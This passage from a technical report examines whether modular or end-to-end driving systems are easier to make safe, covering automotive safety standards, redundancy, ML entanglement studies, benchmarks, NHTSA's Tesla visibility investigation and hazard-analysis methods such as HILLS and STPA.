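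The recommendation is partly circular. An end-to-end system is a poor fit for a standard written around stable components, but this does not show that it would cause more accidents. Salay and colleagues do give independent reasons for wanting components, mainly that human assessors can understand a complex system more easily when it has them. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), reviewed the software part of the standard again and proposed how to adapt each requirement for components that learn from labelled examples.

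A second standard, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022), covers part of what ISO 26262 leaves out. It concerns hazards from functional insufficiencies, which can arise without any fault. The insufficiency may lie in the specification of the whole vehicle's behaviour, or in the specification or performance of its electronic elements. Engineers can apply the first category to design B, because they can ask whether the shuttle's intended behaviour is safe without knowing how its network works. The standard therefore seems to depend less on modules than ISO 26262 does. It is still in force, but ISO has marked it for revision and registered a project for a second edition.

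In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which adapts and extends both earlier standards for vehicle systems that use AI. It does not exclude any AI method, even the end-to-end systems that Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to rule out. But it leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, and it applies where they can allocate safety requirements to the AI technology. It also has an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, although Salay and colleagues thought the software-unit level would disappear. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

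*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, shows how to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to an object detector within a larger automotive system. This example resembles design A far more than design B.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, not a full International Standard, but its status is likely to change. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for the first two parts of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and Part 2 covers general requirements. Part 2 is meant to apply to any AI technology, and later parts are meant to add detail for particular methods such as machine learning.

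### Dividing a requirement between two channels

Safety engineers also use decomposition to make strict requirements achievable. Suppose the shuttle is allowed to fail to react to at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000,000. To confirm this rate with 95% confidence by direct testing, the team would need about 3 million encounters without a failure, which would take roughly 82 years at 100 encounters a day.

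If two independent channels can each apply the brakes, the team can divide the requirement between them, so that each may miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Showing that a channel meets this limit takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, or 30 days, and the team can test both channels at the same time.

The entire saving depends on the two channels failing independently. Suppose that in 1 encounter in 100,000, mud on the shared panel blinds both channels. That adds 10 misses per million to the 1 that the team allowed for, so the shuttle now fails 11 times as often as the requirement permits. Making each channel ten times more reliable, apart from the mud, would only reduce the total from 11 misses per million to just over 10. The 30 days of testing would probably not reveal the problem either, because they include only 3,000 encounters and the mud blinds both channels once in 100,000. The engineers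 have to use the design to argue that the channels are independent, by showing that they have separate panels, power supplies and routes to the brakes.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*, part of ISO 26262, covers both dividing requirements and analysing dependent failures. The published edition dates from 2018, and the comment period on a working draft of the next one closed in March 2026. The 2011 edition that Salay and colleagues examined highly recommended "independent parallel redundancy" for handling errors at ASIL D, the strictest level, but made no recommendation for or against it at levels A and B.

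In design B, the team can divide the requirement between the network and the radar, but not within the network. The network's parts learned together from the same images, and there is no boundary at which anyone could show that one part would work when another failed. Salay and colleagues suggest using several pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement reveals a possible error. The team could similarly train two whole driving networks, but it would then need a rule for what to do when one steers left and the other brakes. Different training data also does not guarantee that both networks will recognise a person behind an umbrella.

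### An assurance method that starts from an allocated requirement

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe enough for its role, also depends on a system having parts. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes six stages. Engineers define the component's role, turn its safety requirements into measurable targets for a model, and gather evidence about the data, training, tests and deployment. The result is a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence that a system is safe for a particular use.

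AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system, which engineers obtain through a separate hazard analysis. In the first stage, they decide which of these apply to the learned component. The argument rests on the explicit assumption that the hazard analysis identified the right requirements. If that analysis missed the crouching pedestrian, a team could complete all six stages for the shuttle's detector and the shuttle could still run her over.

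The worked example is a detector for stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many camera frames it will have of each, and how far away it must recognise a sign to stop comfortably. From this, Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

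- The detector finds a stop sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 m.
- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

These figures make sense only because of the parts around the detector. At the shuttle's ten images a second, a false detection in under 1% of frames would mean up to 360 an hour. That would be intolerable if each one stopped the car, so a later part has to combine several frames before the car acts. If a team measures the first requirement's 95% over all frames together, a detector could also pass by finding 19 signs in every frame and never finding the twentieth.

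None of the three requirements could apply to design B, because its network does not report objects or their positions. The team could treat the entire network as the component and give it the shuttle's own requirement, to stop at least 2 m short of a pedestrian. The later stages of AMLAS would still help the team organise its evidence about data and testing. But the requirement would be just as hard to verify for the network as for the whole shuttle, so allocating it would achieve nothing.

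### Modules that are less separate than they look

The best reply to the case for modules is that design A does not satisfy the four premises either. Its diagram may make the parts look more independent than they are, and reviewers who trust it could be worse off than reviewers who know they can't see inside the system.

Suppose design A's detector reports every pedestrian 1 m closer than she really is. Nobody notices the error, but during trials the engineers adjust the planner until the shuttle stops at a comfortable distance. They end up setting the planner to stop the shuttle 1.5 m short of the reported position, which is 2.5 m short of the person. A year later the team retrains the detector, and its distances become exact. Because the planner hasn't changed, the shuttle now stops 1.5 m from people and violates its 2 m requirement.

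In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) list this kind of entanglement among the risks of systems that use machine learning. Even within one model, a change in the values of one input can alter how the model uses all the others. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also warn that when a system combines the outputs of separate models, improving one model may make the whole system less accurate, so keeping models separate does not necessarily solve the problem.

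*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) traces the problem to missing specifications. It compares learned components with tax software that has separate parts for income, deductions and the final report. If the deductions are wrong because the income was wrong, the fault is in the income part. Correcting that part can expose existing mistakes elsewhere. But other components may learn to compensate for a learned component's usual mistakes, so correcting those mistakes can cause new ones.

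*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists the objects and activities in the image, a language model writes 500 possible captions from that list without seeing the image, and a ranker picks the caption that fits best. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption put the bear on top of one. When people corrected the list, the caption got worse. The language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely, so the new caption included a person wearing them.

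Nushi and colleagues measured these effects on 1,000 images. They paid online workers to correct one component's output, fed the corrected output back into the system, and asked workers to judge the resulting captions.

| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
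| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, both when only the activities were corrected and when the objects were corrected too. The first drop was a net change of only seven captions, which could be chance. The individual examples are evidence that the effect exists, but the averages are weaker evidence that it is large. On average, the components were fairly separable. Correcting them one at a time gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, or 27.5 in total, and correcting them all together gained 29.1. But a safety engineer cares less about averages than about cases like the teddy bear, where a correction makes things worse.

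The system's designers had also assumed that the detector was the best component to improve, but the best one was the ranker. A diagram and an expert's judgement were not enough to locate the problem, even with only three components. Kästner and colleagues ask how engineers can then expect to build reliable systems from many more components, such as the 18 learned models in Baidu's Apollo driving system.

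However, the experiment also supports the case for modules, because the interfaces between them made entanglement possible to measure, even though they did not prevent it. Nushi and colleagues could correct one component at a time only because the components exchanged lists of words and sentences that people could read and edit. They state this as a condition of their method. Design B has no list of pedestrians, so nobody could correct the list and see whether the shuttle drove better.

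Design B has an advantage when the detector is retrained. Perception and braking adjust to each other when the team retrains the network, so no separate planner keeps a setting that compensates for an error the detector no longer makes. However, the team can't tell which adjustments training has made. In design A, the engineers could have avoided the problem by recording which version of the detector they used to tune the planner and retuning the planner each time they retrained the detector. An evaluator could uncover this problem in a workshop by asking what would have to change if the detector became more accurate.

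Kästner and colleagues also point out that entanglement is older than machine learning. Telephone engineers encountered it when call forwarding and call waiting, two features developed separately, were both set to handle the same call on a busy line. Engineers still divide such systems into parts because nobody can keep a whole system in mind, and the imperfect division works most of the time. Learning algorithms do not have this limit. Some entries in the captioning competition used several components, but others used a single model. On this view, the four premises describe what people need to examine a system, which may be more than an algorithm needs to build one.

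They advise engineers to expect unknown interactions and design for them. Engineers can isolate parts so that they affect each other only through a few controlled channels, and can decide in advance what happens when the parts' outputs conflict. For example, if cruise control, emergency braking and a map each give a different speed, the car can always choose the lowest. The shuttle could follow the same rule, and reviewers could examine the rule without knowing how any part computed its speed. But the rule would cause more needless hard stops, just as letting either the camera side or the radar trigger the brakes did.

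## Are modular driving systems easier to make safe than end-to-end ones?

Companies build both modular and end-to-end driving systems, so cars offer the best available test of the case for modules. Engineers can check a modular system more easily and can usually find which part made an error, but no public study has yet shown that modular systems crash less often.

### Four routes for a missed pedestrian

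Shuttle designs A and B are two extremes, and many current systems lie between them. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey that draws on 114 papers and other resources, call a system end-to-end if its developers optimise it as a whole for the final driving plan, even when it has recognisable steps along the way. The shuttle could therefore take at least four forms:

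```
1. Modular            camera -> detector -> tracker -> planner -> brakes

2. Fully end-to-end   camera -> one network -> brakes

3. Jointly trained,   camera -> shared features -> planner -> brakes
   readable outputs                  |
                                     +-> pedestrians, lanes, forecasts

4. End-to-end with    camera -> one network -> check -> brakes
   a safety channel   radar ---------------------^
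```

Suppose a woman steps out behind a large umbrella, and the image contains only weak evidence that she is a person.

In the modular shuttle, the detector might rate the chance of a pedestrian at 40%. If it reports only what it rates above 50%, the tracker and planner receive nothing, and the shuttle drives on. Supporters of end-to-end learning want to avoid losing information this way, because the planner might have slowed the shuttle if it had received the 40% estimate. Afterwards, though, engineers can see from the empty list of pedestrians that they should examine the detector.

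In the fully end-to-end shuttle, the weak evidence can influence the brakes directly. Training may or may not have produced a network that slows for anything uncertain in its path. If the shuttle hits the woman, the engineers have an image and a brake command that was too weak, but they can't tell from these whether the network failed to detect her or treated her as someone who would wait.

An early example of the third design is UniAD, a research system from 2023. It detects and tracks road users, maps the road, forecasts movements and plans a path. Its developers trained all these steps to improve the planned path. If a car using it hits a pedestrian, engineers can check whether the pedestrian appears among the tracked road users and where the system predicted the pedestrian would go.

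These readable outputs are less conclusive evidence of what the planner uses than the list in the modular shuttle. UniAD's steps exchange "queries", sets of numbers that the network learns to use. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) classifies these queries as a hybrid of explicit and implicit information. The planner may therefore use information that is missing from the readable outputs, or ignore information that is in them. Guan and colleagues warn that correct intermediate outputs do not guarantee a safe action, and that joint training can make it harder to find the component responsible for a failure. Engineers could test how the intermediate steps affect the shuttle's driving by removing a pedestrian from them and checking whether the shuttle still brakes for her.

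Reviewers also need to know whether the finished vehicle still produces the readable outputs. Developers sometimes train a network to label pedestrians because this improves its driving, then remove the labelling part to reduce computing time. The labels are then unavailable to a monitor while the vehicle is driving and to investigators after a crash.

Some newer systems produce written explanations of their decisions. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1, for example, outputs a chain of causes. According to Guan and colleagues, such explanations may not reflect how a system actually chose its path, so a sentence about slowing for a pedestrian is weaker evidence that the pedestrian affected the plan than a test in which removing her from the scene changes it.

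### What a safety channel can catch

In the fourth design, the network still misses the woman, but the radar may detect her and stop the shuttle. Guan and colleagues describe several checks that developers can place after a learned planner. A monitor can reject a path that leaves the road, breaks the speed limit or makes the time to collision too short, and a simpler fallback can then take control.

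Such checks affect what the network should output. A monitor cannot easily check a steering angle in isolation, but it can compare a planned path with the road edge and the positions of other road users. A team that intends to add a monitor therefore has a reason to choose a network that outputs a path, and it can make that choice before any training.

Setting the monitor's threshold again means balancing the safety of pedestrians against that of standing passengers. At 15 km/h the shuttle needs 2.9 m to brake, 0.8 m for the 0.2 seconds before the brakes take effect, and the required 2 m gap. The total is 5.7 m, or about 1.4 seconds of travel, and a monitor that intervenes later than this won't preserve the gap. One that intervenes at 3 seconds will brake for anyone within 12.5 m, including people who would have finished crossing before the shuttle reached them. Guan and colleagues warn that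 a monitor can be so cautious that the vehicle freezes, or so permissive that it achieves little.

The monitor also needs its own source of information. If it checks the planned path against pedestrians found in the same camera image, it will approve a path through the woman with the umbrella, because she is missing from its data too.

A safety monitor that works well can make it hard to see how often the network fails. If the network misses ten people during trials and the radar stops the shuttle each time, the record shows no collisions. Guan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report what triggers the safety layer, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress and comfort. The shuttle's team would want to count interventions even if it never published the count, because a rise after retraining would be an early sign of trouble.

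### Redundancy inside the network

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, January 2026) proposes building redundancy into the learned part itself. It applies the practice of dividing a strict safety requirement between independent channels to transformers. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn how much weight to give each piece of their input.

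The design gives each kind of sensor its own encoder, a network that turns raw data into a numerical description. All the encoders produce descriptions in the same form, so the next part of the system can combine them. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder, which works from laser distance measurements, still supplies a description of the road. Separate decoders turn the combined description into outputs such as the positions of objects or driving commands.

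Kirchner and colleagues compare the combining step to the voting used in conventional safety systems, but in a learned combination, training determines how much the radar counts. The shuttle's fixed rule lets the radar stop the vehicle even if the camera side detects nothing. If the camera is right in almost every training example, a network may learn to give the radar little weight, and the camera could then outweigh the radar in the rare case where only the radar is right.

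The implementation they outline is also less redundant than the general design. It projects the lidar measurements onto the camera's image, aligns them with the camera feed and passes the combined data through one vision transformer. An alignment error would affect both sources, and a fault in the shared transformer would affect everything after it. Reviewers can see both dependencies in a diagram, just as they can see that the shuttle's two sensors share a panel.

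Kirchner and colleagues present a concept without test results, and they leave for future work whether the encoders are really independent. Their proposal could keep a car moving safely when a sensor visibly fails. It does not yet justify dividing a safety requirement between the encoders, because that would require evidence that they seldom miss the same pedestrian.

### Why modular assurance may reach its limits

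Engineers can currently approve one module against its interface and later replace it without approving the whole vehicle again. Ullrich and colleagues expect this approach to reach its limits in fully autonomous driving, because the modules will have circular dependencies.

A car needs to understand context, because two roads with the same amount of free space can call for different driving. Suppose one is a motorway with a queue in the right lane. On the other, a school has just let out and a school bus is waiting, so children may run out between parked cars. To drive safely there, the car has to use its understanding of the situation to decide where to look and how fast to go, so information flows from later steps back to earlier ones. Prediction and planning also depend on each other, because what other people do depends partly on what the car does.

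Such a circle could go wrong in the shuttle when a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The prediction module forecasts that she will wait, because the shuttle is not slowing down. Because of that forecast, the planner does not slow the shuttle down. Both outputs are within their permitted ranges and both modules could pass their own tests, yet neither has established that the woman has noticed the shuttle.

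Ullrich and colleagues also point out that there is no end to the rare situations a vehicle can encounter. Automated vehicles in the United States have driven into wet concrete and failed to make way for emergency vehicles. Developers can add a dedicated function, such as a siren detector, but this doesn't help with the next unforeseen situation and makes the system more complicated. The hope is that an end-to-end network trained on enough varied situations will cope with new ones.

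This is a reasoned forecast based on a literature review, not a measurement of how often modular assurance has failed. It is a good reason to test the modules together once they form a loop, which analysts using STPA would do anyway. It is a weaker reason to prefer an end-to-end network, because the same circular assumption about the pedestrian could develop inside the network, where nobody could read the prediction.

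Ullrich and colleagues favour an architecture that keeps specialised modules but connects them through learned interfaces, though they describe their own version of it as hypothetical. They note that most deployed systems are still modular, partly because end-to-end systems are harder to verify and early ones performed worse in conditions unlike their training data.

### What the benchmarks measure

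Researchers usually compare driving systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test situations with a scoring rule. Guan and colleagues explain that the scores come from quite different kinds of test.

| Test | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, often on the nuScenes recordings | Compares the planned path with the one a human driver took | Whether the system can recover from its own mistakes |
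| Non-reactive simulation, such as NAVSIM | Scores a plan for safety, progress and comfort on real sensor data | How other road users would respond to the vehicle |
| Closed-loop simulation, such as Bench2Drive | The system drives in a simulator, and its actions change what happens next | Whether the result holds on real roads |
| Tests of rare situations, such as Fail2Drive | Researchers change the conditions and measure the drop in performance | How the system handles the rare events nobody included |

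Open-loop scores are particularly poor evidence of safety because they average the distance between the network's position and the human driver's. Suppose one network matches the human driver perfectly in 999 recordings but in the thousandth puts the car 5 m too far ahead, where it hits a pedestrian. Its average error is 5 mm. A second network stops 20 cm from the human driver's position every time and hits nobody, but its average error is 40 times as large.

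A network can also get a good open-loop score without using the camera much. If the recorded car is already slowing down for someone, the network can predict the next two seconds fairly well by continuing to slow down. On the road, it would have to start the braking itself. Guan and colleagues cite research showing that systems do rely on the vehicle's own speed and motion in this way.

Better tests reduce these problems. Scores that include safety predict results in closed-loop simulation better than average distances do, although some systems still rank differently in the two. Fail2Drive runs the same situation with and without a controlled change, and strong systems can do much worse with the change. For the shuttle, the two runs might use the same crossing, with the pedestrian first in ordinary clothes and then in a carnival costume.

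Guan and colleagues list UniAD as an influential example of a system with readable intermediate steps, but they classify its evaluation as open-loop or otherwise limited. Its structure may well help engineers find faults, though those results provide little evidence of how safely it would drive.

The survey also cannot show which design is safer, because it covers end-to-end systems and does not compare them with modular ones under equal conditions. It concludes that the public evidence consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees.

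*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) is a narrative review that compares the two approaches without new driving tests. It recommends further work on hybrids and offers twelve yes-or-no criteria for choosing an architecture. Kapse applied the criteria to ten systems from 1989 to 2023. The abstract reports seven correct recommendations, while the main text reports seven that were "correct or partial". Even a perfect score would show only that the criteria reproduce developers' choices, some of which may have been unsafe.

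### What the developers have chosen

Ullrich and colleagues describe Tesla and Wayve, which are often treated as end-to-end companies, as adopting "modular end-to-end" concepts that combine joint training with some recognisable structure. That places both companies closer to the third shuttle design than to the second. It also separates them less clearly from Waymo and Mobileye, which are often treated as keeping separate or redundant parts.

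Nvidia is even harder to classify. Its Alpamayo-R1 model is end-to-end, but the company also promotes a safety stack that runs in parallel with the learned one, as in the fourth shuttle design.

The choice of sensors is separate from the choice between a modular and an end-to-end system. In Ullrich and colleagues' comparison, Tesla uses only cameras, Wayve uses cameras and radar with optional lidar, and Waymo, Mobileye and Nvidia use all three. Some of their company sources date from 2021, so details may have changed. Guan and colleagues add that companies may use learned planners internally without publishing enough for outsiders to compare them. An outside reviewer can therefore be more confident about which sensors a car has than about how its software is organized.

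When Tesla dropped radar in 2021, Elon Musk wrote that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He added that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough.

The first argument has some force. The shuttle's radar added as many as 10 needless hard stops per 1,000 hours, and a system has to decide which sensor to trust when two disagree. The second argument is weaker, because people also crash in fog, and engineers can use sensors that work differently from human senses. Radar should often keep working when glare or dust blinds a camera, although, as with the shuttle, its value depends on how often both sensors miss the same object.

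Waymo and Tesla both improve their systems in repeated cycles of data collection, development and release. Ullrich and colleagues describe Waymo's Safety Determination Lifecycle as the more general framework and Tesla's Data Engine as one aimed at the peculiarities of AI. Such a cycle can correct unforeseen hazards, but only after a vehicle has encountered them.

### An investigation into cameras that could not see

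In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog, dust and similar conditions. Tesla's decision to rely on cameras is part of that investigation. The crashes involved Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com, the investigation initially covered four crashes, including one in which a Tesla with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian.

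NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem broadly, as a failure of "system engineering controls" to react to poor visibility. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall, and expanded it to cover an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) located the problem in one function, degradation detection, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

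By then NHTSA was looking at nine crashes. Jalopnik quotes the agency as saying that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect the impaired visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. The agency found similar crashes in Tesla's responses, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had updated the function after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis in October 2026.

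An architecture evaluation could have raised this hazard at design time. Tesla introduced degradation detection when it switched from cameras and radar to cameras alone, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relays a Reuters report. An evaluator comparing diagrams of the two designs would see that a warning function had replaced a sensor. The obvious question is how a car with only cameras can tell when they are blinded, since a hazy image and an image of an empty road may both show no vehicle.

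A quality scenario would also have led to the question of whether the driver would have time to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and dust has cut visibility to 60 m. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over, the car covers 69 m before the driver brakes. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 55 m. The warning therefore has to come about 125 m before the stationary vehicle, which is more than twice as far as the cameras can see.

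A warning triggered by the obstacle will therefore come too late, however good the network is. The system has to react to the dust itself, before an obstacle appears. On the same assumptions, the driver can stop within 60 m only at about 59 km/h or less. The evaluators could have turned this into a requirement that the car slow down as visibility falls, or recorded an architectural risk if nobody had decided what the car should do.

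An analyst using STPA would find the same hazard by asking what happens if the warning is not given or comes too late, the two failures NHTSA describes. The hazard does not depend on whether the driving software is modular. A car with a separate detector, tracker and planner would also face it if the car had only cameras and relied on a warning that came late.

A hazard is easy to find in a diagram once the crashes are known, but some people at Tesla may have found this one without hindsight. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by the website Electrek, mentions earlier reports that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. It also says that NHTSA has demanded material related to an internal document whose name translates roughly as "Radar saves us". The document's contents are not public.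 If these second-hand reports are accurate, the company was able to find the hazard. An evaluation could have recorded the engineers' objection and connected it to a decision, but it could not have forced the managers to decide differently.

According to the same item, NHTSA is examining a 2024 change to the warning, from red with a sound to yellow without one. Frequent loud warnings annoy drivers and may teach them to ignore every warning, but a silent warning is easier to miss. The form of the warning is therefore a tradeoff point that evaluators could have marked for testing with drivers.

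An ATAM team could not have calculated how often the finished function would overlook glare or dust, because that takes recordings and road tests in those conditions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks Tesla about the system's capabilities, design strategies and testing. An ATAM team would have wanted the same information before the cars were on sale.

The hazard changes again when there is no driver. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial use of its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The vehicle has no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal, so nobody inside can take over in the usual way after a warning. Any protection against poor visibility has to slow or stop the vehicle without relying on an occupant to take over. In an ATAM workshop, "remove the driver" would be a growth scenario that shows which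 protections depend on a person.

### Why the crash records do not settle the matter

Comparing Tesla's crashes with Waymo's would not show which architecture is safer, even if the crash records were complete, because the fleets also differ in where they drive, who supervises them and which sensors they carry.

A fleet's overall crash rate depends partly on where it drives. Suppose two fleets each have 2 crashes per million miles in town and 0.5 on motorways. One drives 90% of its miles in town and has 1.85 crashes per million miles overall. The other drives 20% in town and has 0.8. The first appears more than twice as dangerous, although the two are equally safe on each type of road.

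Supervision can distort the comparison even more. A supervised car crashes when the system makes a dangerous error and the driver fails to correct it. If drivers correct 99 errors in 100, a supervised system can make 50 times as many dangerous errors as an unsupervised one and still have half as many crashes. Drivers also become less attentive as a system improves. If the system makes half as many errors but drivers now correct only 98 in 100, the number of crashes stays the same.

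A crash in California on 13 October 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate failures of the driving system from failures of supervision. According to Digital Trends, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. If his account is right, the system failed to respond to the closure while he was asleep, and the driver monitoring may have failed to detect that he was.

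The exposure data are also limited. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is one for every 356,000, but this rate could understate the risk because most of those vehicles may seldom have used FSD in fog or dust. It would be more useful to divide the crashes by the distance driven with FSD engaged in poor visibility. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to report too few crashes.

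Outsiders know less about crashes than the regulator does. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three more fatal crashes from federal filings and question how much the public can learn from redacted records. The category combines two products, Autopilot and FSD, so even a correct count would be little evidence about either design.

Tesla's driverless fleet avoids the problem of the supervising driver, but it is small. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a notice about a petition still under review, estimates it at 1,000 vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If each vehicle drove 100 miles a day, that would take more than eight years, and the software would change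 many times during that period.

A fairer experiment would keep everything the same except the architecture. The shuttle's team could install designs A and B in identical vehicles with the same camera, alternate them daily on the same route, and count how often the radar channel has to stop the shuttle for a pedestrian the camera side missed. If one design misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the other misses 2, the team would need about 23,500 encounters with each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At 100 encounters per shuttle per day, that would take one shuttle about 16 months, or ten shuttles about seven weeks.

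## Can hazards be found without a diagram of modules?

Analysts can compare designs A and B over tens of thousands of encounters only once both shuttles are finished. To find design B's hazards sooner, they need something they can examine item by item, but the software between that design's camera and brakes is a single item.

Analysts who have no diagram of modules can divide the system in another way. Stefanakos and colleagues applied their guide words to the mammography robot's services, meaning the sensing, deciding and moving it does to support a person. An analyst can list these services without knowing how the software is organised. Other researchers have divided a learned system by level, behaviour, the steps of its training, or the claims in its safety argument.

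### Three levels of one system

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes HILLS, a version of HAZOP that analysts apply at three levels. The system level covers the user, the hardware and the data passing between parts. The lifecycle level covers the work of developing the learned component, such as collecting and labelling data. The inner level covers the network's layers, the successive stages of its calculation.

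At each level, the analysts list the items to examine, called nodes, and combine guide words with something each node does or handles. For example, "wrong" and "label" give the deviation "wrong label". Qi and colleagues call the findings at the two lower levels latent hazards, because a wrong label causes no harm until a vehicle acts on it. They give some of HAZOP's guide words new meanings, so "less" refers to too little data instead of too little liquid. They also add five guide words: wrong, invalid, incomplete, perturbed (an attacker has altered the data) and incapable (nobody can label part of the data).

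Their case is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. The published analysis covers only perception. These are three of its entries:

| Level | Deviation | Possible result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No action | The current pushes the vehicle off course | The camera briefly sends no data | A second guidance system that uses sound |
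| Lifecycle | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Someone makes a labelling mistake | Check the labels |
| Inner | Wrong extraction of features | The detector loses information from the image | An unsuitable setting in a layer that condenses the image | Choose a different way of condensing it |

The entries become less specific at the lower levels. Drifting in a current is a hazard specific to this vehicle and place, but an unsuitable layer setting could affect any network that processes images. The inner-level entry does not identify which object the vehicle would overlook. The vehicle is also modular, since its detector passes a location to a path planner, so the case does not test HILLS on an end-to-end system.

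It is also unclear how to connect the levels. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for shared guide words, so that analysts who find "no localisation" at one level ask whether it causes "no action" at another. They concede that this works only in the ideal case where analysts have chosen identical words. Matching guide words would also miss that a wrong label could lead to no action. As an alternative, they sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes and effects by probabilities, but its numbers are illustrative and they leave its practical use open.

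The following year, some of the same researchers turned to STPA. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that used STPA on systems with learned components. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none analysed the inside of a component. All 31 produced safety requirements or something similar, but only four listed a new architecture among their results.

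The team's own method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for the developers' decisions and for the network's layers. The worked example is an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a score called the reward. Analysts using ordinary STPA can find that the brake might not receive the right signal. With the extra loops, Qi and colleagues trace this to causes such as a reward that omits a secondary goal, or a layer that loses detail by summarising too large a patch of the image.

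Reviewers could check the second cause for shuttle design B before training. If its camera image is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, a person half a metre wide and 8 m ahead is about 20 pixels wide in the image. If the layers shrink the image 32-fold in each direction, she is narrower than one cell of their output. The network may still detect her, because each cell can hold many numbers. But the amount of shrinking is likely to be a sensitivity point, and the engineers choose it at the design stage.

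Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as identifying hazards "comprehensively" and STPA as identifying them "partially", but they did not count hazards. They rate the time required as high for DeepSTPA and low for STPA. Their baseline was another team's STPA of a braking system, and they say the result is unsurprising because DeepSTPA includes more control actions. The comparison is reasonable evidence that adding loops leads analysts to ask more questions, but not that the answers would prevent more accidents.

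### Phases of behaviour

A network without modules still does different things at different times. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) uses this to adapt STPA to networks trained by reinforcement learning.

| STPA step | What analysts do in RL-STPA |
|---|---|
| Define losses and hazards | The same as before |
| Model the control structure | Divide the mission into subtasks, using its phases, expert judgement, or groups of situations in which the network's internal activity is similar |
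| *(added)* Train and evaluate | Train one network on the whole mission, then test it on each subtask separately |
| Identify unsafe control actions | Ask how the network could act with the wrong strength, at the wrong time, in the wrong context, or not at all |
| Identify loss scenarios | Disturb the sensors, motors and surroundings by increasing amounts and study the failures |
| Derive safety requirements | Set limits on where the system may operate, and decide what to change in training |
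| *(added)* Apply countermeasures | Retrain, then return to the subtasks |

The largest change is in the fifth row. In ordinary STPA, analysts reason about why a controller might give a dangerous command, but here they run experiments to find out, because the reasons lie in the network's parameters.

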